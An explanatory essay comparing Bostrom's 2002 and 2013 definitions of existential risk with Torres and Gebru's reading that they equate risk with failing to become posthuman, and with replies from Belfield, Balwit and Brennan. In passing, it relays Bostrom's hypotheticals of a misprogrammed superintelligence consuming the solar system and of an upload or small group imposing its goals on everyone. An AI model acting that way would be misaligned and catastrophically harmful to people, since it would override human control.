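# Does "existential risk" mean failing to become posthuman? Torres and Gebru's reading of Bostrom

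## What Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers say

An existential risk, as most researchers use the term, is a risk of human extinction or of another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2002 paper and reworked it in 2013, and it has since become common in warnings about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), object to the concept. On their reading, avoiding existential risk means protecting a utopia drawn from transhumanism, rather than ordinary human survival. Transhumanism is the view that people should be able to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres advises readers to "look under the hood"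 when someone talks about the existential risk from AI. This is part of a wider critique of seven related ideologies, which Torres and Gebru call TESCREAL. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* is a guide to their paper and articles on it.

Much of the disagreement turns on Bostrom's wording, and the wording changed between the two papers.

### The 2002 definition and its four classes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Besides death, Bostrom applies "terminal" to harms that people survive but that leave them little chance of the sort of life they aspire to, such as permanent severe brain injury, a lifetime prison sentence and the permanent enslavement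 of a people.

The definition has the same two halves. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, but he would classify it as an endurable risk. He doesn't define "potential" separately, so readers have to infer its meaning from his four classes of existential risk.

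A *bang* is the relatively sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, through an accident or a deliberate act. For example, people might ask a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to do so.

In a *crunch*, human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity. For example, civilization might collapse after using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, and the survivors might never regain present technology.

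In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable." Bostrom imagines an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, that keeps improving its own intelligence until it can impose its selfish preferences on everyone else.

In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilization arises but changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in minuscule amounts. This could happen if minds that copy themselves at computer speed competed for resources, and those that never played or did anything else unproductive drove out the rest.

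"Posthumanity" or "posthuman" appears in the definitions of crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but not in the definition of bangs or the general definition of existential risk. Bostrom explains in a note that the word means "a society of technologically highly enhanced beings", with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives, "that we might one day be able to become." He refers the reader to *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which he had written with others in 1999.

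A crunch is a catastrophe because humankind never becomes posthuman. Shrieks and whimpers happen to civilizations that are already posthuman, so becoming posthuman doesn't guarantee that a civilization has avoided an existential catastrophe. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Bostrom treats a posthuman world as success. He says that one way to estimate "our chances of creating a posthuman world" is to assign a probability to each way of failing, add these up and subtract the total from one. This calculation doesn't allow for a good future that is neither a catastrophe nor posthuman.

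Bostrom acknowledges that, under the paper's definition of existential risk, a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential catastrophe. He classifies it as a crunch, under the heading "technological arrest". But he considers crunches much less likely overall than bangs and advises readers not to let them dominate their thinking.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

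Bostrom's vocabulary was changing between the two papers. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) distinguishes existential risk from extinction risk and restates the definition in terms of losing humanity's potential for "future desirable development." It also defines the posthuman more loosely, as any radical change in the human condition that comes with technological or economic development. A life expectancy above 500 years or a population above a trillion would be enough, even if nobody's nature were directly modified. Two of the essay's scenarios for the future, "recurrent collapse" and "plateau," reappear in the 2013 paper as kinds of stagnation.

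Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development." This definition keeps both halves of the 2002 version and adds the qualifications "premature" and "desirable". The paper also renames the four classes of existential risk and partly changes their content. They are now human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The 2002 paper doesn't use the terms "permanent stagnation" or "flawed realization". The 2013 definitions of the classes also replace "posthumanity" with "technological maturity".

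The table pairs each class of 2002 with the one it most resembles in 2013.

| 2002 class | What happens | Closest 2013 class | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
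| Shriek | Some posthumanity arrives, but a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually loses what we value | Subsequent ruination, and part of flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good |

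The last row fits least well. In 2002 Bostrom lists both a race to colonize space that burns up cosmic resources and conquest by a hostile alien civilization as whimpers. In 2013 the colonization race belongs to flawed realization, because the trouble is already present in how humanity reaches maturity, and alien conquest belongs to subsequent ruination, because it spoils a future that had started well. Bostrom adds that in practice nobody needs to worry about subsequent ruination now, since all people can do about it today is reach maturity in good order.

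Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In *unrecovered collapse*, humanity loses much of its present capability and never regains it. In *plateauing*, progress levels off permanently before maturity, perhaps under a regime that surveillance and control of brain chemistry have made impossible to overthrow. In *recurrent collapse*, civilization falls and recovers repeatedly without ever reaching maturity.

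Flawed realization has two forms. In *unconsummated realization*, humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's example is a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, so there is enormous wealth and, arguably, nobody to enjoy it. In *ephemeral realization*, humanity uses the technology well at first but starts from a position that is bound to decay, for instance because humanity has splintered into factions that nothing can reunite.

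### What counts as maturity

Bostrom defines technological maturity as attaining capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes. It could also modify and enhance human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run emulations of human brains and wholly artificial superintelligent minds.

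In note 14, Bostrom explains that a mature civilization need not deploy any of the technologies in that list, as long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. A society of superintelligent machines that had not yet invented some of them, but could do so rapidly, would already be mature. By the same reasoning, people who could redesign their bodies but chose not to would be no less mature than people who did. The largest difference between the two schemes is that posthumanity, in the 2002 note, depends on what a society's members have become, while technological maturity depends on what the society is able to do.

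The new term sets a standard at least as high, and Bostrom ranks failure to meet it with extinction because the loss would be so large. His calculation of that loss assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the value of separate lives adds up, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years in total, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Biological humans spread across the reachable universe might live 10³⁴ years in total, and minds running on computers at least 10⁵⁴.

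Bostrom argues that even the smallest of these figures makes extinction an enormous loss. That figure alone cannot explain why stagnation would also be an enormous loss, since a stagnant humanity might live out much of the same billion years on Earth. Bostrom's argument about stagnation relies on what mature technology would add: better lives, more efficient use of resources over immense stretches of time, and a chance of outlasting the Earth.

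### "Humanity" and "premature" extinction

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines humanity this widely because he sees no grounds for thinking that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. If our descendants evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, *Homo sapiens* would be gone. Bostrom writes that this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable, depending on what they had changed into. He adds that permanently closing off every possibility of such a change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe."

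Bostrom considers the case in which humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth, and replies that nothing guarantees such a species would have the qualities we have reason to value. Taken literally, his wide definition of "humanity" would include this species, since it too would be intelligent life originating on Earth, but he writes of it as taking the place of "an extinct humanity". The definition clearly includes our own transformed descendants, but it is harder to tell from the text how far it extends to beings with a looser connection to us.

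Bostrom's 2013 paper places extinction in the class of that name only when it is premature, meaning "before reaching technological maturity." He includes this qualification because nothing lasts forever. If humanity reaches maturity, realizes a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out in the heat death of the universe, Bostrom calls the result an existential success. He had similarly declined in 2002 to classify the eventual exhaustion of the universe's resources as a whimper. But if a disaster destroyed a mature civilization that still had most of its future ahead of it, that would be subsequent ruination.

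### Which classes need a value judgment

Bostrom states that human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive categories. To identify them, an observer needs to know whether humanity has survived and what it is technically able to do. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative categories. A realization is "irremediably" flawed if nobody can feasibly correct it later, and "dismally" flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realized. Applying the second test requires a view about what is valuable. Bostrom concludes that existential risk is in part an evaluative notion, and compares it with "democracy". A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but classifying some real governments requires a value judgment.

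In the 2002 paper, Bostrom gives an extreme example of how much the classification of a risk can depend on which posthuman worlds count as desirable. Suppose that a desirable posthuman world is one that includes as many as possible of the people alive now. Then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a major existential risk, because almost all of those people would die before it came unless there were a breakthrough in life extension or widespread use of cryonics. Bostrom does not endorse this supposition and leaves the question open. In the 2013 paper, he likewise predicts disputes over futures that transform human nature, but expects general agreement on easier cases, such as a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lie unused.

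The two papers treat extinction differently. In 2002, Bostrom says an implicit assumption behind "bangs" (sudden extinctions) is that being alive is not worse than not existing. If not existing were better, a collective decision to die out would not be an existential catastrophe. In 2013, he drops this assumption and counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that is fairly benign according to some theory of value. His definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, and one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

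The 2013 paper's general definition of existential risk refers to "desirable" development, but its test for permanent stagnation is only whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity. A peaceful and contented society that lasted a million years without reaching it would therefore count as permanent stagnation, however good life there was.

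## How Torres and Gebru reach their reading

Torres saw early on that the word "potential" was a problem. In 2015, while still working on existential risk, Torres wanted to repair Bostrom's definition. By 2023 Torres was telling readers not to care about existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

### Torres's change of view

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, distinguishes two definitions then in use. Bostrom's concerns Earth-originating intelligent life and its potential. The other is the extinction of our species, and Torres quotes the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. Torres considers only the extinction definition objective, because applying Bostrom's requires knowing what life's potential is, and no fact can settle that. "One answer comes from transhumanism," Torres writes, and that answer is becoming posthuman, with ever more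 productivity, information processing and population. An anarcho-primitivist might answer that life will reach its full potential when humanity goes back to hunting and gathering.

Torres then tests both definitions on imaginary cases. Suppose that over millions of years natural selection turns humans into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* is gone, so on the extinction definition this welcome change is a catastrophe. Or suppose that somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist, and its copies make themselves superintelligent, kill every human, colonize space and prosper. If potential means what transhumanists mean by it, intelligent life from Earth has lost none of it, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres knows that Bostrom does count such a massacre as an existential catastrophe, and attributes the mismatch to the definition's wording.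 Torres suggests defining the victims as the present population or "any future population that we care about."

Sirius (2023) reports in a Mindplex magazine interview, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that Torres came to transhumanism as a critic. Torres later joined the transhumanists, believing that the technologies were inevitable and that it was better to help steer them. In 2021 Torres published essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* against longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in stronger versions, the main one.

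At a 2023 event with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave three reasons for leaving the movement. After reading scholars who weren't white men, Torres found the movement's picture of the future impoverished. Torres also found the arguments from population ethics, which deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be, weaker than hoped. Finally, Torres had read about utopian movements that became violent, many of which combined a vision of a perfect future with broadly utilitarian reasoning. All three are reasons to reject a certain ideal of the future. They count against the concept of existential risk only if the concept contains that ideal, so Torres's case against the concept depends on Torres's reading of Bostrom.

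In the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres uses nearly the same two definitions for a new purpose. Extinction is now the "colloquial" sense of existential risk, and Torres says that of course people should care about it. The "canonical" sense is anything that would keep humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential. Torres explains this potential as a race of superior posthumans, colonies across the universe and giant computer simulations full of happy digital people. Transhumanism is now the only answer given to what potential means, whereas in 2015 it was one of several.

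### The TESCREAL bundle and who claims what

Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper together, because it had become unmanageable to list every movement each influential person belonged to. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organized transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform the world very quickly, and cosmists hope to re-engineer the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible.

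Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top. The reading of Bostrom connects the two. If an existential risk is anything that would deprive humanity of a posthuman future, then longtermists who prioritize reducing existential risk are working for the transhumanists' goal, whatever they personally think of enhancement. The reading also helps Torres put "doomers", who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, in the same camp as "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. In Torres's view, both groups want the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to ruin it.

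The paper was published in *First Monday* in 2024, and its main thesis concerns eugenics. According to DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the race to AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that people in this race use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. DAIR's summary doesn't mention existential risk. In a digest titled *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, the organization Globaia describes existential risk, in longtermist thinking, as anything that would destroy humanity's "vast and glorious" potential, and lists becoming posthuman as central to fulfilling that potential.

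The close reading of Bostrom is mostly Torres's. Torres alone wrote the 2015 essay and the Truthdig article, and Torres said at the live event that Bostrom had first defined existential risk "in terms of transhumanism." Gebru said there that she was mainly interested in the eugenics angle and that she reads this literature only when she absolutely has to.

### The argument in five steps

Torres doesn't number the steps, but the argument in these articles and conversations comes to this:

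1. Transhumanists created the concept of existential risk.
2. By humanity's "potential," Bostrom means posthumanity (in 2002) or technological maturity (in 2013).
3. So if humanity survives but never becomes posthuman or technologically mature, that is an existential catastrophe.
4. Losing this potential would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.
5. So people who work to reduce existential risk are defending a utopia that most of humanity never chose.

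### Transhumanist origins, and a doubtful quotation

The claim about origins is correct. In the abstract of the 2002 paper, Bostrom calls for a better understanding of the "transition dynamics from a human to a 'posthuman' society." He also counts himself among the many people who would like to live long enough to become posthuman. He adds in a note that if a good posthuman world has to include the people alive now, then the 150,000 deaths that occur each day are already part of a potentially existential disaster. This fits Torres's remark to Sirius that transhumanists at first connected existential risk with their own hopes of living forever and turned to the far future during the 2000s.

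Before Torres, Højme objected to the concept on these grounds in *Whose Survival?* (2019), which draws on Adorno and Horkheimer's critique of the Enlightenment to criticize Bostrom's concern with existential risks as transhumanist thought.

Still, a concept's origins don't determine its meaning. Bostrom's 2002 list includes nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts, which people can fear without being transhumanists. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk could define the term as a threat to the survival of the species, without mentioning humanity's potential.

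In the Mindplex interview, Torres goes further and says that existential risk was initially defined as "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman ..." The interview prints this definition in quotation marks, but the words appear nowhere in Bostrom's 2002 paper, whose actual definition Torres had quoted accurately in 2015. Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values" presents avoiding existential risk as a condition of the transhumanist project, but it repeats the 2002 definition. Bostrom comes closest to the disputed wording in his definition of a crunch, which is only one of his four classes of existential risk.

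The interview was spoken, so the magazine may have added the quotation marks. A little later, Torres describes the 2002 paper more loosely, and fairly, as "foregrounding the potential of becoming posthuman." The sentence in quotation marks is best treated as Torres's paraphrase and not cited as Bostrom's.

### What "potential" means

Torres has good grounds for equating potential with posthumanity in Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom does not say what "potential" means in his general definition of existential risk, but when he defines a "crunch", the only potential he mentions is the potential to become posthuman.

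The equation fits Bostrom's 2013 paper less well. There he values technological maturity as a means, because its capabilities "could be used to produce outcomes that would plausibly be of great value."

Torres's shortest paraphrases fail for a simpler reason: they leave out some of the risks Bostrom includes. Torres writes in Truthdig that Bostrom "once literally defined" existential risks as whatever would keep humanity from technological maturity. This covers extinction and permanent stagnation but not flawed realization or subsequent ruination, in which humanity does reach maturity. Similarly, the sentence in the Mindplex interview covers bangs and crunches but not shrieks or whimpers.

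Torres could easily fix the paraphrase by saying that an existential risk is anything that would prevent a *good and lasting* posthuman future. That would cover shrieks and whimpers, and Torres's longer formula in Truthdig, about ruining our chances of a "techno-utopian world," already amounts to this. To fit the 2013 paper, though, Torres would have to replace "posthuman" with "technologically mature." That would weaken the charge somewhat, since a technologically mature society could consist of unenhanced humans with very good technology.

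### When survival counts as a catastrophe

The best-supported claim is that humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom says so himself. In 2002 he uses the crunch he calls "technological arrest" to argue that people should not blame technology for the big existential risks, because without it our chances of avoiding such risks would "be nil." But this is true only because of how he defines existential risk. Someone who would be happy with a long and modest human future might think that giving up dangerous technologies is the safest course. Under Bostrom's definition it can't be, because that modest future is itself an existential catastrophe.

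One of Bostrom's crunches is a world government run by a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that stops technological progress for good. He imagines the movement using advanced surveillance or mind control to stay in power. The reason he gives for including this scenario is that such a government might permanently limit humanity's potential to develop "to a posthuman level," though most people would call it a disaster anyway.

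The crunch most relevant to the claims about eugenics is headed "'Dysgenic' pressures." Bostrom notes that in some places people with more intellectual achievement seem to have fewer children. If this went on long enough, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species," which would count as a crunch even if nobody died.

Bostrom gives the possibility little weight. He points out that IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century and that natural evolution is probably too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. He also expects that parents will soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity. Torres would call this "liberal eugenics," which lets individuals choose what older eugenicists wanted to impose on whole populations. In this passage, Bostrom does treat a decline in inherited intelligence as one way for humanity to fail,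 but he does not propose controlling who has children.

Bostrom also remarked in 2013 that ruling out changes to human nature forever might be an existential catastrophe. Suppose everyone on Earth freely agreed to stay human and found a way to make the decision irrevocable. Their choice might then be an existential catastrophe, however happy they and their descendants were. If they left their descendants free to reconsider, the remark wouldn't apply. So Bostrom's 2013 position doesn't require people to become posthuman, but it commits him to the view that any decision ruling this out forever might be a catastrophe. Many people would reject that view.

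### Deaths and lost futures

Torres told Sirius that Bostrom's concept of existential risk made the loss of the future the main reason extinction would be bad. Earlier writers had sometimes argued that extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent future progress and happiness, but they had put more weight on the deaths of everyone on Earth.

The 2013 paper supports this, since Bostrom writes there that the significance of existential catastrophes lies "primarily in the fact that they would destroy the future." He backs this up by quoting a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends human history. His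 argument, published in 1984, doesn't depend on posthumans. It works just as well if ordinary people live on Earth for another billion years, so treating the loss of the future as the main harm is not in itself a transhumanist idea.

Torres's deeper worry is what people might do in the name of such a future. In Truthdig, Torres gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI doomer. Asked how many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population," and that there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars. Gebru raised a more everyday version of the worry at the live event, saying that this way of thinking lets a billionaire like Elon Musk regard racial discrimination in his own factory as a small concern.

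Bostrom's work also gives some grounds for this worry. In 2002 he argued that a country or coalition might have to attack another state preemptively to stop it from developing a dangerous technology, and that the need to prevent humankind's destruction would override the usual prohibition. He wanted the force to be no greater than necessary and suggested that compensation may be appropriate. But the danger in his example is a self-replicating machine that destroys the biosphere. Someone who cared only about extinction in Torres's colloquial sense could defend the same attack without appealing to posthumanity.

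### Whose utopia?

The conclusion that most people never chose this utopia is a claim about what people want, so it can't be tested against Bostrom's text. In Truthdig, Torres describes the vision as the work of "privileged white men at elite universities and within Silicon Valley," and complains that it doesn't mention what the future might look like from, say, Muslim, feminist or disability perspectives.

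Cremer and Kemp (2024), two researchers who study global catastrophes, make a similar criticism in *Democratising Risk*, though they don't use the acronym. They call their target the "techno-utopian approach," which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximize total well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type and acknowledge that not every publication they associate with it supports every element.

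To show how unrepresentative the approach is, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, with a median age in the early thirties. In another survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. But these figures only describe transhumanists and philosophers, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept some or all of transhumanism's premises. Most people have almost certainly never been asked, and this evidence doesn't show whether they would refuse.

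Torres and Gebru's best example is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They are right that Bostrom's scheme puts this in the same broad category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They go too far in saying that his scheme makes the two morally equivalent, though Bostrom's own phrase, "of comparable seriousness," is not much easier to accept. They also overstate his standard for success when they say he counts anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" as failure. For Bostrom, a mature civilization fails only if its future is dismally and irremediably flawed, or if something later ruins it.

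Cremer and Kemp draw a milder conclusion than Torres. They want to keep studying how humanity might die out or collapse, but separate that work from any theory of which futures are worth having. They would also give the public more say in judging the risks.

Bostrom's own list of existential risks included a version of the critics' fear. In one of the shrieks in the 2002 paper, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The posthuman world that follows may reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers." For Bostrom, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on the values, while Torres objects both to the values and to anyone imposing them.

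## The replies, and how far they answer the critics

People who work on existential risk or belong to the effective altruism movement have answered Torres several times. Few defend Bostrom's wording. They more often argue that a better definition has replaced it, or that Torres attributes Bostrom's hopes to people who don't share them.

### Ord's definition

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are valid. Torres argued that Bostrom builds transhumanism and space settlement into the term "existential risk" by counting every future short of technological maturity as a failure. Belfield doesn't dispute this reading of Bostrom, but replies that the philosopher Toby Ord avoids the problem in *The Precipice* (2020).

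Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens it. The forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* gives both definitions, along with Ord's caveat that "humanity" is not meant to exclude the environment, other animals or our successors. Ord drops technological maturity from the definition, as well as the separate clause about extinction, which becomes one way among others of destroying potential.

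Ord leaves the use of that potential to a "Long Reflection," a period in which humanity would work out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Belfield points out that supporters of the reflection would hold off on human enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it was over. If humanity then decided never to become posthuman and never to leave Earth, longtermists could see that as one way of using its potential rather than as destroying it. Under Bostrom's 2013 scheme, the same decision could count as permanent stagnation if humanity made it before reaching technological maturity and never reached it later.

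Torres answers by quoting Ord's book, which says that keeping humanity forever in its present form "may also squander our legacy, relinquishing the greater part of our potential." This doesn't flatly contradict Belfield, because Ord says "may" and is writing about staying human forever, whereas a society that decides to stay human can still change its mind later. But the end of the sentence is hard to explain away. If people who stay as they are give up the greater part of humanity's potential, then most of that potential lies in becoming something else. Ord apparently believes this, even though his definition is neutral on the point.

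The new definition does help, because a reader can accept it and reject Ord's view of what it protects. But this also leaves it with little content of its own. It depends entirely on the word "potential", and Torres complained in 2015 that no fact determines what humanity's potential is. The anarcho-primitivist in Torres's example could adopt the definition unchanged and conclude that the invention of farming was the existential catastrophe, if it turns out to be irreversible.

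Not everyone has switched. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post that compares the two definitions, readers have "probably heard most often" Bostrom's later wording. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) still finds it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to." Greaves asks, among other things, whether to define an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value, meaning the value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

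That choice matters to the critics. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a future with 10⁵² lives, the equivalent of Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ life-years for minds on computers. This chance alone adds 10⁴³ lives to the expected total, making the 10¹⁶ lives that ordinary humans could live on Earth negligible by comparison. Removing that chance would then be an existential catastrophe, even if the future on Earth stayed perfectly safe. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, another attempt at definitions, accepted roughly this conclusion and wanted the term to cover getting stuck without further progress, even in a future with "good lives for billions of people." This is only one comment, but the commenter shares the critics' reading of the term and approves of it.

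### Longtermism without transhumanism

Avital Balwit, a longtermist who is not a utilitarian, objects that Torres misdescribes longtermism. Balwit writes that when longtermists talk about potential, they mean first of all the people who could exist and enjoy being alive, and that they agree much more about what to avoid than about what to build. They want to avoid extinction and any "lock-in" that later generations could not undo, such as a totalitarian regime with perfect surveillance. In Balwit's experience, transhumanism is a fringe view among longtermists. Some hope for a spacefaring civilization, and others might prefer a peaceful, healthy humanity that stays on Earth for the next billion years.

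Balwit also accuses Torres of cutting quotations short. Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that a disaster from which civilization could recover would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind." In the next sentence Bostrom adds that perhaps people should simply view both a collapse of civilization and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes." The correction is fair and weakens the charge that Bostrom considers ordinary disasters trivial, but it doesn't change which disasters he calls existential.

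On human nature, Balwit stresses that Bostrom worries about the "permanent foreclosure" of change and Ord about preserving humanity "forever." Balwit takes both to be protecting future people's choice without making it for them. That is a reasonable reading of the two passages, but it doesn't fit permanent stagnation, which can happen even if nobody took the choice away. Balwit offers a billion peaceful years on Earth as one way to fulfill our potential, but they would count as stagnation if technology leveled off early enough. And Balwit still uses Bostrom's definition, faulting Torres in the same reply for never arguing that climate change meets it.

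An employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, argued in another reply that Torres's real target is a kind of technological utopianism. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, years after the Bostrom papers that Torres quotes, and meant it to be compatible with any empirical view about how best to improve the long-run future. To show how little longtermism commits anyone to, the writer imagines a person who cares only that the world contains exactly one jar of Marmite. This person could agree that the far future matters most, because one jar for millennia is better than one jar for a week. The writer concedes that some early longtermists arguably overemphasized the utopian version.

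Both replies successfully answer the claim that longtermists must be transhumanists. The claim about Bostrom's definition is separate, as the Marmite example shows. If longtermism is compatible with almost any idea of a good future, each longtermist has to get that idea from somewhere else. A longtermist who adopts Bostrom's classes of existential risk also adopts some of his ideas about the future.

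A critic might also say that the variety is superficial. Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism." On Gleiberman's account, transhumanists first rebranded their project as a humanitarian effort to save lives, and its promoters later embedded it in effective altruism under the name longtermism. If Gleiberman is right, Balwit's observation that most longtermists have never heard of particular transhumanist claims is less reassuring. But this argument is about the motives of leaders and funders, which can't settle what a definition covers.

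### Shared premises and separate beliefs

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan sees some use in the label. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but they share assumptions that an outsider could easily miss. One is that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly assumes that everyone in these conversations believes all of their premises. An effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without accepting transhumanism.

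Brennan describes existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of "a greatly curtailed future (such as a 1984-style dystopia)." That example makes the concept look less controversial than it is, because almost anyone would call Orwell's world a catastrophe. The critics object that Bostrom's scheme also covers a contented society whose technology stops advancing.

Brennan says that Torres and longtermists disagree about priorities because they disagree about facts. People who think AI might cause human extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. Longtermism might even make climate change more urgent. Brennan cites Ord's estimate that climate change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, and thinks this should lead a longtermist to seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes.

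This is sound for extinction, but no forecast can settle whether a stalled but happy world is a catastrophe. Brennan comes close to saying so at the end of the essay, which also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *The TESCREAL Bungle*. By that point, Brennan calls the dispute with Torres "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like." That is a disagreement about values, much closer to the one Torres describes.

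Torres denies treating the bundle as a single creed. In an FAQ about the acronym, Torres says that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count as "TESCREALists." One forum commenter who had followed Torres's work still found Brennan's description accurate. Another thought the essay was a great retort to Torres but doubted it would work against other people who use the label, many of whom probably have stronger arguments.

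Another comment under the essay supports the critics on grounds of existential risk. The commenter argued that if a few people build an extremely powerful AI, their extremism or bad values could be locked in forever, so outsiders have good reason to examine those values now. The commenter cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist behind the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as proof that such extremism does real harm. Others replied that the fraud looked like ordinary white-collar crime. Bostrom's scheme includes the locked-in future as a flawed realization, so someone who shares the critics' suspicion of AI companies could use his concept against those companies.

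The commenters also argued about Bostrom's 2002 entry on "dysgenic" pressures. A defender said that a list meant to cover every existential risk should include even wildly implausible ones, such as demon-summoning. This explains why Bostrom would list something he thought unlikely, but he needs his definition of a crunch to explain why the survival of a less intelligent humanity would be a catastrophe.

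### Bostrom's case without posthumans

Some of the best material for a reply is in Bostrom's own papers. The smallest of Bostrom's estimates of what an existential catastrophe would cost is 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, lived by biological humans who never leave Earth. Suppose somebody lowers the risk by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, so the expected gain is:

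10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

This is a hundred million lives, without assuming any enhancement, uploading or space travel. Belfield makes a similar point with a shorter future, the lifetime of an average mammal species. If that is a million years, a steady population of a billion would add up to 10¹³ lives, and the same small reduction in risk would be worth 100,000 lives.

The calculation gives a far larger number when it includes software minds. Bostrom starts from 10⁵² lives, allows only a 1% chance that this figure is right, and supposes that risk falls by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. These multiply to 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion.

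The smaller sum is enough to make extinction very serious for anyone who accepts that future lives count and that their value adds up. It gives no reason to think the same of stagnation, which need not prevent any of those lives.

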